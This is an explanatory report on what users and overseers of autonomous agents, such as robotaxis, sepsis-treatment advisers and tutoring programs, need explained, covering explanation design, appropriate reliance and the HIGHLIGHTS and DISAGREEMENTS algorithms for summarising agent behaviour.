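# What users and overseers of autonomous agents need explained, in vehicles, healthcare and education

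## Users, overseers and the explanations they need from an agent

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Some agents carry out the action themselves, as a self-driving car does when it brakes. Others only recommend it, as hospital software does when it suggests a dose and a doctor decides whether to prescribe it. Explainable AI is research on making such systems understandable to people. This is hard with large neural networks, because even the engineers who train them often cannot tell why they produce a given output.

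A *user* is someone the agent serves or who acts on its output, such as a passenger, patient or learner. An *overseer* approves, supervises, corrects or investigates the agent, as remote operators, hospital committees and regulators do. The same person can be both, like a doctor who prescribes on an agent's advice but also rejects a bad dose it recommends. Users and overseers can need very different explanations. When a car stops, a passenger may want to know why within two seconds, while a regulator investigating the stop has weeks and wants to know whether the car would do it again.

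### The parts of an agent

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on its actions. In one hypothetical case, a car approaches a parked van that hides a pedestrian crossing.

The *state* is the agent's representation of its situation at one moment, here the car's speed, its distance from the van and the blind spot behind the van. The available *actions* are to keep the same speed or slow to walking pace. The *reward* is a number the designers attach to what happens, say −1 for every second the car takes to pass the van and −1,000 for hitting somebody. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

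A *Q-value* is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state and then following its policy. Suppose passing the van takes three seconds at full speed and eight at walking pace, and there is a 1% chance that someone steps out. Suppose the car could stop in time only at walking pace. Keeping speed then has a Q-value of −3 − (0.01 × 1,000) = −13. Slowing down has a Q-value of about −8, if we ignore the short wait when someone does step out. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value slows down. Ninety-nine times in a hundred nobody steps out, and the passenger can't see why the car slowed.

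The agent has to learn these numbers. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update rule for Q-learning, a standard method that corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward received and s′ the next state, while max selects the best action a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the estimate for slowing down is −10. The car slows, loses a second (r = −1) and reaches a state where the best Q-value is −7. With γ = 1, the target for the new estimate is −1 + (−7) = −8, and with α = 0.5 the estimate moves halfway there, to −9.

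Some agents have no Q-values because engineers wrote their policies by hand or planning software generated them, but their strategies still need explaining. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) uses "agent" for any system whose strategy can be formally captured or simulated.

### Why a sequence of decisions is harder to explain than a classification

A classifier makes one decision about one input. For example, it might label a scan as showing a tumour, and a common way to explain the label is to highlight the part of the scan that influenced it most. Much of the early work in explainable AI concerned systems like this. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues trace this focus to a research programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

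Researchers can apply the same highlighting to an agent. They might learn that the van influenced the car's choice to slow down, but they would not learn what slowing down was meant to achieve or what the car would do next if a child ran out. Baier and colleagues object that feature attribution in general leaves out how an action contributes to the agent's long-term objective and how the agent expects to deal with the consequences.

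The consequences of an agent's action may come late. One example is software that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes an agent by Raghu and colleagues that chooses among five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The agent receives a reward only at the end of a patient's record, and the reward is positive if the patient survived. A true explanation of why it recommends a certain amount of fluid now is therefore a claim about the patient's eventual survival, which the agent estimates from other patients' records and which a clinician cannot check by looking at the monitor an hour later.

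An agent may also face too many states for anyone to consider them all. Amir and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's decisions depend on speed, weather, road conditions, distances and a stream of sensor data, and that even a very experienced driver has never considered many of the combinations. Their examples are a child running after a ball and a tyre exploding on a nearby car. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that a basic reason for wanting explanations is that nobody can list, and therefore test, every scenario in which a complex system might fail.

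Simplifying the states helps less than one might hope. The AI Clinician, a sepsis system from Imperial College London, sorts patients into 750 states (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). A committee that spent one minute on each would need twelve and a half hours. The simplification also has a drawback. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) note in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that the system considers only the patient's current state, so it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice.

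### Local and global explanations, before use and afterwards

A *local explanation* describes why the agent took or advised one particular action. A *global explanation* describes how it behaves across many situations. Amir and colleagues illustrate the difference with a medical agent. A local explanation gives the reasons the agent prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient. A global explanation shows which treatments the agent would choose for a range of patients, or for the different courses their illnesses might take.

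A doctor at the bedside mostly needs a local explanation. A hospital committee deciding whether to allow the agent onto the ward needs a global one, because a good justification for one dose doesn't show how the agent treats patients with failing kidneys. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of events or a single action. Explanations of a sequence fall between global and local, and suit someone reconstructing the minute before a crash.

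People can receive an explanation before they use the agent (*ex ante*) or after it has acted (*ex post*). Amir and colleagues found that most earlier work explained single decisions in retrospect. They therefore proposed the *agent summary*, a short selection or description of the agent's behaviour that a person can study in advance. An algorithm picks the situations worth showing.

Global explanations tend to come before use and local ones afterwards, but not always. A passenger who hears "slowing for a hidden crossing" just before the car brakes has received a local explanation in advance. After a collision, a regulator may want a global explanation of whether the car always behaves like this beside parked vans. The term "post-hoc" in technical papers can cause confusion because it usually means that researchers produced the explanation after the agent's training. Such an explanation can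 still reach people before they use the agent.

### A robotaxi, an intensive-care adviser and a tutoring program

Three cases show how much these needs differ. The first is the driverless taxi. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported in October that the American company Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo employs remote assistance staff, who advise a vehicle while it keeps control of its own driving. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff do not watch the cars continuously. They answer specific requests from a car, which can use or reject their advice. In February, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. Lawmakers are more distant overseers. That same month, the US senator Ed Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to each of seven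 operators, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, according to a later investigation report from his office.

The main example in intensive care is the AI Clinician. Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 patients, and it recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for each four-hour period. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* distinguishes systems that learn a policy for a series of fluid decisions from systems that only forecast how much fluid a patient will need or whether the patient will respond to it. The forecasting systems are not agents in this sense, because they leave the doctor to work out the treatment.

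The tutoring program chooses a learner's next exercise or hint. Its state might include the learner's recent answers and an estimate of which skills the learner has mastered, and its reward might be a score on a later test. Any one choice matters little, but a poor policy can waste months of a child's schooling, and the child is unlikely to notice.

| Case | What the agent chooses | Users | Overseers |
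|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Speed, path, when to stop | Passengers | Remote assistance staff, emergency crews, regulators |
| Intensive-care adviser | Doses to recommend | Clinicians, patients | The prescribing clinician, hospital committees, regulators |
| Tutoring program | The next exercise or hint | Learners, teachers who plan lessons around it | Teachers, schools |

### Time, expertise and accountability

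Which explanation is useful to a person depends on how much time they have to take it in, how much expertise they have to judge it, and how accountable they are for what follows.

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that a decision at the bedside requires an explanation people can understand quickly, whereas a scientist studying a large data set may have hours or days. A study by Nagendran and colleagues gives a rough idea of how quickly. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for simulated patients, which took about 83 seconds per case. The doctors took just as long when the screen also showed an AI recommendation with an explanation, so any time they spent on the explanation left less for the rest of the case.

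Expertise affects whether a person can tell a good explanation from a bad one. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of people judging the quality of tutoring feedback with AI help, cites earlier evidence that non-experts are more prone to *over-reliance*, which means following the agent when it is wrong. This is a problem for tutoring because learners do not yet know the material. Expertise in the subject is also different from expertise in the agent, so an intensive-care consultant who knows sepsis well may never have heard of a Q-value.

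Accountability is harder to establish. Habli and colleagues start from the view, held by many philosophers, that a person is morally responsible for a decision only if they controlled it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. A clinician who uses the AI Clinician controls the final prescription, but does not control how the software arrives at its recommendation and has little way of understanding it. Legal liability is a separate question, and the law adds its own duties to explain.

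Habli and colleagues see a dilemma for clinicians who get advice from software. The software adds little if clinicians work out their own view of every case, but if they accept its advice blindly, they give up much of the control and understanding that made it fair to hold them responsible. A patient could then reasonably ask why the clinician followed the advice.

The dilemma is real, but checking a recommendation sometimes takes less work than making the decision from scratch. In one example from Habli and colleagues, electronic records cannot capture some of the ways a patient loses fluid, so the software might recommend more fluid for a patient who the clinician can see already has too much. A clinician who knew about that gap in the data could catch the error with one look at the patient. Explanations can offer a way out of the dilemma by pointing to such checks, but not by merely making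 the advice sound reasonable.

The constraints combine differently for each person. The intensive-care doctor has a minute or two, deep medical knowledge and responsibility for the outcome. The hospital committee has days to decide whether to install the system and is responsible for that decision. A robotaxi passenger has seconds, usually no technical knowledge and no responsibility for the driving, but gets hurt if the driving goes wrong.

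### Mental models and appropriate reliance

A *mental model* is a person's working idea of what the agent can and will do. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model lets the user interpret and predict the system's behaviour, simulate it mentally and recognise its limits. But Amir and colleagues cite research showing that people's models of systems are incomplete and unstable, and that people have trouble using them to predict what a system will do.

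Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, warn that when nobody explains an agent's behaviour, users make up their own explanation, which may be wrong. The passenger beside the parked van may decide that the car slowed because it detected a pedestrian. They will then expect the car to speed past the next van if the pavement looks empty, and will misread what it does.

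Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* that people's trust in a system should match what it can do. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Explanations should therefore aim for trust that fits the agent's abilities, rather than simply for more trust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system too much and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them, which undermined the benefits of automation.

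A better target than trust is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the agent when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that neither trust scores nor the rate at which people agree with the system can measure this. For example, a doctor who trusts an agent and accepts all ten of its dose recommendations, nine of which are right, scores 90% for accuracy but still gives one patient the wrong dose.

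Explanations can make people's decisions more accurate without measurably helping them reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them AI advice that was right 75% of the time. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without them. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy rose mainly because people agreed more with a system that was usually right.

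The same experiment tested a second kind of transparency, showing people the separate assessments that the AI had made from the photographs and from the technical data. People then followed correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). If those rates held for other systems, the extra information would make decisions worse wherever the advice was right less than about 55% of the time. An agent that does well on average may be right less often than that in the unusual situations where a person most needs to catch its mistakes. The participants were amateurs making one-off judgements about used-car prices, so the figures may not carry over to an intensive-care ward.

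However, professionals also seem susceptible. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued the explanations that came with AI advice, but the explanations did not change how much of the advice they accepted. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were meant to judge. The researchers concluded that the explanation reassured participants, who were not weighing it as evidence.

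Sepsis raises a further difficulty because doctors do not agree on the right dose. Nagendran and colleagues measured how much a recommendation shifted doctors' prescriptions, and found that adding a simple explanation shifted them no more than the recommendation alone. They could not count how often the doctors were right to change their prescriptions. Appropriate reliance is still the right aim, but it is very hard to observe when nobody knows the correct answer at the time and the outcome comes much later and has many other causes.

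## Finding out what each person needs to know

AI experts write most explanations of AI systems, and they tend to write them for other AI experts (Sipos, Schäfer et al., *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, 2023). A design team can avoid this by finding out what each person needs to know before it builds anything. The best place to start is the decision that person has to make.

Amir and colleagues name four decisions people make about agents: choosing between them, working with one, setting how much it may do on its own, and approving its strategy. They use search-and-rescue robots to show how the decision affects what a person needs to see. An operator who wants to know a robot's blind spots should probably see what it does when a wrong move could cause a collapse. Someone choosing between two robots should see where they would act differently. Amitai and Amir (2021) tested the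 second idea in *I Don't Think So*. People compared agents more successfully when they saw situations in which the agents would act differently than when they saw a separate summary of each.

The decision establishes why someone needs an explanation. In *Why, Who, What, When and How about Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2020) also ask who it is for, what it should contain, when to give it and how to evaluate it. Choosing what it should contain often requires a compromise between an explanation its audience can easily understand and a *faithful explanation*, which reports what actually produced the agent's behaviour. A doctor with one minute needs a simple account, but if simplifying it changes the reason given, the doctor may override good advice or accept bad advice.

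### Interviews and question banks

*How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) compared three ways of asking staff at a German IT company what they wanted explained about their personnel software. Nine people were interviewed, first speaking freely and then going through a checklist of typical needs. They named 133 distinct needs, or almost 15 each. A survey of 188 people produced 364, about two each, and a focus group of six produced 27. The interviews' advantage over the survey was much smaller when the time of everyone involved was counted, at about 11 needs per hour against 9.

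However, the methods found different needs. Of the 133 needs from the interviews, 105 came up in neither the survey nor the focus group. The order of questions also seemed to matter, because nine other interviewees who saw the checklist from the start named only 105 needs. These groups were small, and a longer list is not always better, since some of the "needs" were requests for missing features.

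The best-known checklist for AI systems is the question bank that Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) published in *Questioning the AI*. It has nine main categories, which would look like this for software that recommends sepsis treatment:

| Category | Example question |
|---|---|
| Input | Which patients' records did the developers use? |
| Output | What does it recommend, and for how long? |
| Performance | How often is it wrong, and for which patients? |
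| How | What does it generally base its doses on? |
| Why | Why this dose for this patient? |
| Why not | Why not more fluid? |
| What if | What would it recommend if blood pressure fell further? |
| How to be that | What would have to change for it to recommend stopping the drug? |
| How to still be this | How much could the patient change without changing the dose? |

Liao and colleagues started their question bank with questions that existing explanation methods could answer, then interviewed 20 designers and related staff at IBM about what their users asked. They acknowledge that they did not ask the users themselves. The bank mainly covers systems that make predictions, so a team using it for an agent should add questions about what the agent is trying to achieve and what it will do next.

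Sipos and colleagues checked the question bank against real use. They watched 12 art historians search for images for their own research and think aloud for about 25 minutes each, without prompting them to discuss explanations. The researchers found 11 questions to add to the bank's 49, including how updates had changed the system and who was responsible for it. They also had trouble telling some of the original questions apart, such as how the system makes predictions and what its overall logic is.

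A question does not always reveal the need behind it. For *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), Liao, Pribić and colleagues interviewed nine doctors and research nurses about planned software for predicting events such as unplanned hospital admissions. They asked what participants would want to know about the system, why, and what a good answer would look like. They collected 54 questions, three to 12 from each person.

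One participant wanted to know which algorithm the system used and why the developers had chosen it. The reasons she gave showed that she wanted to know what the system might miss, so that she could decide when to rely on her own experience. "At the end of the day we are responsible for what this does," she said. A short list of the system's known weaknesses would serve her better than a technical account of neural networks.

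### Observation and hidden humans

Watching people at work, as Sipos and colleagues did, can uncover needs that people wouldn't think to mention in an interview. But an observer may spend a week on a ward without seeing the emergency in which an explanation matters most. People also have no reason to speak up if they don't realise they have misunderstood the system.

A team can stage rare events in a *Wizard of Oz* study, where a hidden person plays the part of the machine. CSIRO's *Wizard of oz*, a guide from the Australian research agency, recommends this method for designing conversational explanations. Erdmann and Neal used it in 1971 to test a self-service airline ticket kiosk, according to *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024). Designers can use the method to learn how people phrase their questions, which is hard to guess. In *Conversational Interface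 for XAI*, Jentzsch, Hoehn and Hochgeschwender (2019) found that people asked for explanations in very different ways even during an apparently simple task.

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), 13 participants, about one in ten, suspected that the supposed AI was a person, mostly because of a typo or a slow reply. A more serious problem for explanation design is that a hidden human can give sensible answers that no available software could produce. The team should therefore limit the human to information the finished agent would have.

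People deciding whether to adopt a system can question someone who knows it. *Information That Matters* (2024) used this method for two systems, an employment prediction algorithm and a health wristband for the care of older people. Participants asked whatever they needed to know to judge whether to adopt the system. The same format would suit a hospital committee.

### What triggers the need for an explanation

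A team also has to decide when an explanation should appear. Krause and Vossen (2020), in *When to explain*, distinguish direct triggers from indirect ones. Direct triggers are usually questions or commands, but they also include urgency, such as when the agent detects a danger that the person has overlooked. Indirect triggers include confusion, lack of trust, the agent's uncertainty and conflicting beliefs. A person may also understand the agent and still disagree with its plan.

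Krause and Vossen suggest detecting confusion from signs such as lowered eyebrows, a rising tone of voice or an "um", which indicates more uncertainty than an "uh". They had not yet built this into an agent. Deters and colleagues tried to detect the need for explanations from biometric data, but according to Klünder, this did not prove reliable.

Surprise may be a more practical trigger for explanations. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) covers robots that help with kitchen cleaning and choose actions using explicit beliefs and goals. The more an action surprised people, the more they wanted an explanation. They preferred short explanations that gave the robot's intention and the relevant circumstances. Software can look for surprising actions without reading anyone's face, and the researchers proposed an algorithm to do this.

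What people want to know also depends on whether the surprising action was a failure. Participants in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) wanted to understand the robot's reasoning when it did something unexpected that was not a failure, but after a failure they were more concerned with fixing it.

Software that recommends doses could automatically show an explanation when the recommended dose differs greatly from the current one. This would still miss some of the most dangerous cases, because a wrong dose can look routine. The software should therefore also show a warning when its estimate is uncertain or when it lacks data that a doctor could check, even if the dose looks normal.

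### Interviews about an agent for factory operators

The demand for explanations may depend on how much the agent does by itself. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, studied a planned agent for the chemical company REHAU. It would help operators set up machines that melt plastic and press it into shape. A learning classifier system learns a collection of if-then rules, so it can show an operator which rules led to a recommendation. The agent could work at four levels of autonomy:

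1. It predicts the quality that the operator's settings will produce.
2. It suggests settings.
3. It chooses settings and asks the operator to confirm them.
4. It adjusts the machine by itself while the operator supervises.

REHAU's Director of Smart Factory expected operators to ask for fewer explanations as the agent became more autonomous. He thought process engineers, who investigate faults, would probably want more, because operators would know less about how the machine had reached its current settings. He also expected experienced operators to ignore the agent and rely on their own knowledge.

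Four other interviewees agreed that people with substantial experience would find some recommendations obvious and need no explanation for them. Three of the four thought that newcomers would often want more explanation, but that very experienced staff might also want more depth before accepting something they had not worked out themselves. Two of the four, both former operators, thought attitude and motivation mattered more than experience.

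The former operators recommended explanations of two or three sentences, without graphs. Interviewees thought operators would care only about the few rules that applied at the time, and one suggested a maximum of four. A process engineer would want to examine the whole model, which two interviewees said should have no more than 15 to 20 rules for this task.

This is thin evidence. It comes from a pilot interview with the director, attended by some of his staff, and four interviews of about 45 minutes each. None of the five main interviewees was working as an operator at the time, and the agent did not yet exist. Heider and colleagues also found that operators at one plant seemed to want explanations much more often than those at another, where one person sometimes runs several production lines. Only one interviewee came from the second plant, so the difference could just be that person's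 opinion.

Even if the director is right about autonomy, operators who ask for less explanation may still need just as much. At the fourth level they still supervise the machine, but they have less first-hand knowledge to help them notice a mistake.

### Stated wishes and better decisions

People can also ask for more explanation than they need. Klünder describes a "why-not mentality", in which people say yes to any explanation offered because they see no downside. Their answers to questions about imagined situations can differ from what they would want in practice.

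*Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) describes a study in which 372 people saw a robot fail to hand over a cup. The study used six versions of the failure, varying how the robot moved and whether it shook its head. In every version, participants said the robot should explain itself, so their answers did little to show when an explanation was necessary. Their answers about what the robot should explain were more useful. When it shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed, and when it kept moving its arm, they wanted to know what it was trying to do.

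People may also fail to ask for something important. The IBM designers repeatedly ranked performance near the bottom of users' needs, especially for people without a background in AI. They worried that accuracy figures were hard to interpret and might not match users' experience. Those are good reasons to present the figures carefully, but a hospital committee could hardly approve a system without knowing how often it is wrong.

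An explanation that people like may not change what they do, as in the nurse-scheduling experiment. For each item people say they want explained, a team can ask what they would do differently depending on the explanation. If a doctor would prescribe the same dose whatever the explanation contained, it does not belong on the bedside screen. The team still needs an experiment to find out whether the remaining items help people make better decisions.

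### Two specifications for one intensive-care system

Suppose a hospital is considering sepsis software like the AI Clinician. The design team watches doctors prescribe, then interviews doctors and committee members with open questions before using the question bank. Finally, a hidden colleague supplies recommendations for simulated patients, including one who already has too much fluid. The team might write these two specifications:

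| | Intensive-care doctor | Hospital committee |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Prescribe the recommended dose, change it or ignore it | Approve the system, reject it or restrict its use |
| Time available | About 10 seconds, within a decision that takes a minute or two | Several hours of reading and a meeting |
| Knowledge assumed | Expert knowledge of sepsis, none of reinforcement learning | Medicine, pharmacy and some statistics, spread across the members |
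| What the person answers for | This patient's prescription | Allowing the system onto the ward, and the conditions of use |
| When to explain | Automatically if the dose changes sharply or important data are missing, otherwise on request | Before approval, after a major update and after a serious incident |
| Main questions | Why this dose and not the current one? What should I check? | How does it treat different kinds of patient? When is it wrong? Who is responsible for it? |
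| Form of explanation | Local: two or three short sentences beside the dose | Global: an agent summary covering selected patients, error rates and a chance to ask questions |
| Leave out | General accuracy figures and details of the training data | Reasons for individual doses, except as examples |

The doctor might see: "More vasopressor, no extra fluid. Blood pressure is still low after two litres. Readings from 14:10; fluid lost through drains not recorded." The first two sentences answer the "why" question, provided the agent really did base its recommendation on low blood pressure. The doctor can see from the last sentence what to check at the bedside.

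The doctor needs to know when the readings were taken because the patient may have changed since then. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, reviewed 58 studies and identified four aspects of what users need from an explanation: its format, completeness, accuracy and how current it is. A complete explanation would take the doctor longer to read than the decision should take, so this one has to leave some information out.

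In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend fast, concise and unobtrusive explanations for people using a deployed agent. They say experts evaluating an agent before deployment need a summary of what it has learned, in terms they can understand.

The two specifications also affect each other. The committee might learn from its summary that the system recommends too much fluid for people with failing kidneys, and approve the system only if it warns doctors about this. The team would then have to add that warning to the doctor's specification and fit it within the 10 seconds.

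## Choosing which behaviour to put in an agent summary

The hospital committee's specification calls for an agent summary covering selected patients, and the design team has to choose them. Fifty simulated runs of 1,000 states produce 50,000 states in total. A summary made of five clips, each 40 states long, can show only 200 of them, or 0.4%.

A clip of this kind is a *trajectory*, a series of consecutive states with the action the agent took in each. The selection problem is to pick the k trajectories from simulated runs from which a person can learn most about the policy. Amir and colleagues suggest that a summary should cover the states likely to interest its user, suit the user's goal and give some idea of how likely each situation is. These aims can conflict, because emergencies are interesting but five clips of them reveal little about an ordinary journey. The simulator also limits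 the choice, because no method can pick a clip of a snowstorm from runs without snow.

### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm of the same name that later studies still use as a baseline. It looks for states in which the choice of action matters a lot. The *importance* of a state s is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values there:

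I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The gap is small on a city street, where taking the next turn instead of this one may add a few seconds, and larger at a motorway exit, since missing it can mean a long detour.

The algorithm works while the simulation is running, which saves storing all the runs. With the settings that Amir and Amir used, it goes as follows:

1. Run the agent and keep its latest 40 states and actions in memory.
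2. Calculate the importance of each new state.
3. Select the state if the summary has fewer than k clips. If the summary is full, select the state only if it is more important than the least important one there, and discard that one's clip.
4. Wait for ten more states, then save the 40 in memory as the new clip. It holds the important state, the 29 before it and the ten after it.
5. Select nothing else until 50 states have passed since the important one, so that clips do not overlap.

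Amir and Amir repeated this over 50 runs with k = 5. The last step can make the summary omit a serious event. For example, if a minor hazard enters the summary and a near-collision follows 20 states later, the near-collision happens after the clip ends but before the algorithm can select another state.

Suppose a car can brake, hold its speed or change lane. It meets five situations in the order B, D, C, A, E, far enough apart for the algorithm to consider them all, and the summary has room for two clips.

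| State | Brake | Hold speed | Change lane | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open road | 10 | 11 | 10.5 | 1 |
| B: pedestrian by day | 9 | −40 | −5 | 49 |
| C: pedestrian at dusk | 8 | −38 | −6 | 46 |
| D: lane closed by cones | 4 | −20 | 6 | 26 |
| E: slow lorry ahead | 7 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

B and D enter the summary because it has room. C then replaces D because its score is higher, at 46 against 26. A and E score too low to replace anything. The final summary shows the car braking for a pedestrian twice, so a viewer learns nothing about closed lanes.

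Amir and Amir therefore proposed a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares a new state only with the most similar state already in the summary. This requires a measure of distance between states, such as the difference in their speeds and positions. C is most similar to B, and C's score of 46 is lower than B's 49, so C stays out. The summary keeps B and D, so the viewer sees the car brake for a pedestrian and change lane for the cones.

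The order of events can still make the summary worse. If the car had met B and C first, and the first two states entered automatically as in the basic algorithm, D would have been left out because it could not replace either pedestrian state. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use a replacement rule that avoids this. When the summary is full and a new clip arrives, their system compares all k + 1 clips and keeps the k that differ most from each other. In the example, this rule would keep the cones whatever the order of events.

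### Where the importance score goes wrong

Suppose the designers give the car a fourth action, reversing at full speed, which has a Q-value of −60 in every state. That is now the lowest Q-value everywhere, so the importance of a state is its best Q-value plus 60. Pleasant situations therefore score higher than dangerous ones.

| State | Original importance | With the −60 action | Best minus second-best |
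|---|---|---|---|
| A: open road | 1 | 71 | 0.5 |
| B: pedestrian by day | 49 | 69 | 14 |
| C: pedestrian at dusk | 46 | 68 | 14 |
| D: lane closed by cones | 26 | 66 | 2 |
| E: slow lorry ahead | 6 | 69 | 2 |

The open road becomes the most "important" state, so HIGHLIGHTS includes it in the summary along with the pedestrian by day. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness, which matters little in Pac-Man, where the player has at most four moves. But a sepsis agent choosing among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor will nearly always have some absurd option.

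One remedy is to subtract the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest, as in the last column. Amitai and Amir do this, following earlier work by Huber and colleagues. The absurd action then has no effect on the score. But the closed lane now scores only 2, the same as the slow lorry, because braking and changing lane are both acceptable there. The score no longer reflects how disastrous holding speed would be.

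A more serious problem is that the importance score relies on the agent's own Q-values. Suppose another car's agent has never learned that cones are dangerous, and its Q-values for the closed lane are 5, 6 and 6. That state has an importance of 1, so HIGHLIGHTS drops it when the second pedestrian appears. The diversity variant drops it when the lorry appears, if its distance measure puts the lorry closer to the cones than to the pedestrian. Neither summary then shows the closed lane, where the agent may drive into the cones.

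Amir and Amir suggest combining importance scores from several agents, so that a state one agent scores too low can still be noticed if another agent has better Q-values. Saulières mentions another approach, taken from research on formally verifying neural networks, which gives the user a state as a counterexample to a safety requirement. This does not depend on how the agent scores the state, but someone has to think of the requirement first.

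### The two Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir tested whether their summaries help people tell a good agent from a bad one. They trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants recruited online watched summaries of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. Each participant compared all three pairs of agents with every type of summary.

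The first experiment, with 40 participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS with randomly chosen clips and with the first clips from the agent's play, which is like watching an agent until you run out of time. The odds of choosing the better agent were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If people were right half the time with a comparison summary, they would be right 70% of the time with an odds ratio of 2.38 and 92% of the time with one of 12.09.

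The first clips did worst on the pair that should have been easiest, the agents with 200 and 2,000 games of training. The better agent seemed to take more risks early on, and participants rated it lower for that. HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips only on the middle pair, the agents with 400 and 2,000 games.

The second experiment, with 48 participants, tested the diversity variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Compared with random clips, the odds of a correct choice were 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 3.06 times as high with basic HIGHLIGHTS. The two versions differed significantly only on the hardest pair of agents, where the odds were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Participants often explained their choice by saying that the weakest agent got caught by a ghost, which the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary showed.

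People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. On the easiest pair, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made them more confident than HIGHLIGHTS did (odds ratio 2.82) but did not significantly improve their choices. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't know what it has left out. If so, a committee should not rely on its members' feeling that they have seen enough.

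These experiments support using HIGHLIGHTS, preferably with the diversity rule, to give an overseer a first impression of how competent an agent is. They do not show whether viewers can predict what the agent will do next, because Amir and Amir did not test this.

### Showing where two agents disagree

HIGHLIGHTS is less useful for choosing between two fairly good agents. The same emergencies may rank as most important for both, and both may handle them equally well, so their summaries look alike even if the agents drive differently the rest of the time. Amitai and Amir designed the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm for this choice.

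The algorithm runs one agent, the leader, and checks at every state what the other agent would do. When the two choose different actions, it lets the other agent take over for a few steps, records what happens, then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader. The agents then swap roles, because each one encounters different situations when it leads.

Many disagreements are trivial. One car may overtake on the left and another on the right, and both end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore ranks each disagreement by how different the results are:

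importance = | V(last state of the leader) − V(last state of the other agent) |

V is the sum of the two agents' valuations of a state, with each agent's Q-values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the algorithm compares the original car with one that ignores cones. The original car ends in a clear lane, which both agents value at 0.9, for a total of 1.8. The second car ends among the cones, which the original agent values at 0.2 and the second agent values at 0.8, for a total of 1.0. The importance is the difference, 0.8, so the failure has a good chance of entering the summary. If neither agent had learned about cones, they might never disagree there, and the failure would stay hidden.

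Amitai and Amir tested the method on the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river. They used three competent agents that averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. The 74 participants saw either DISAGREEMENTS summaries or separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries of each agent. Those who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries were significantly better at picking the stronger agent in all three pairs. Many in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, which Amitai and Amir attribute to a single clip of it hopping between logs. The DISAGREEMENTS videos also showed both agents on one screen, so the layout may account for some of the advantage.

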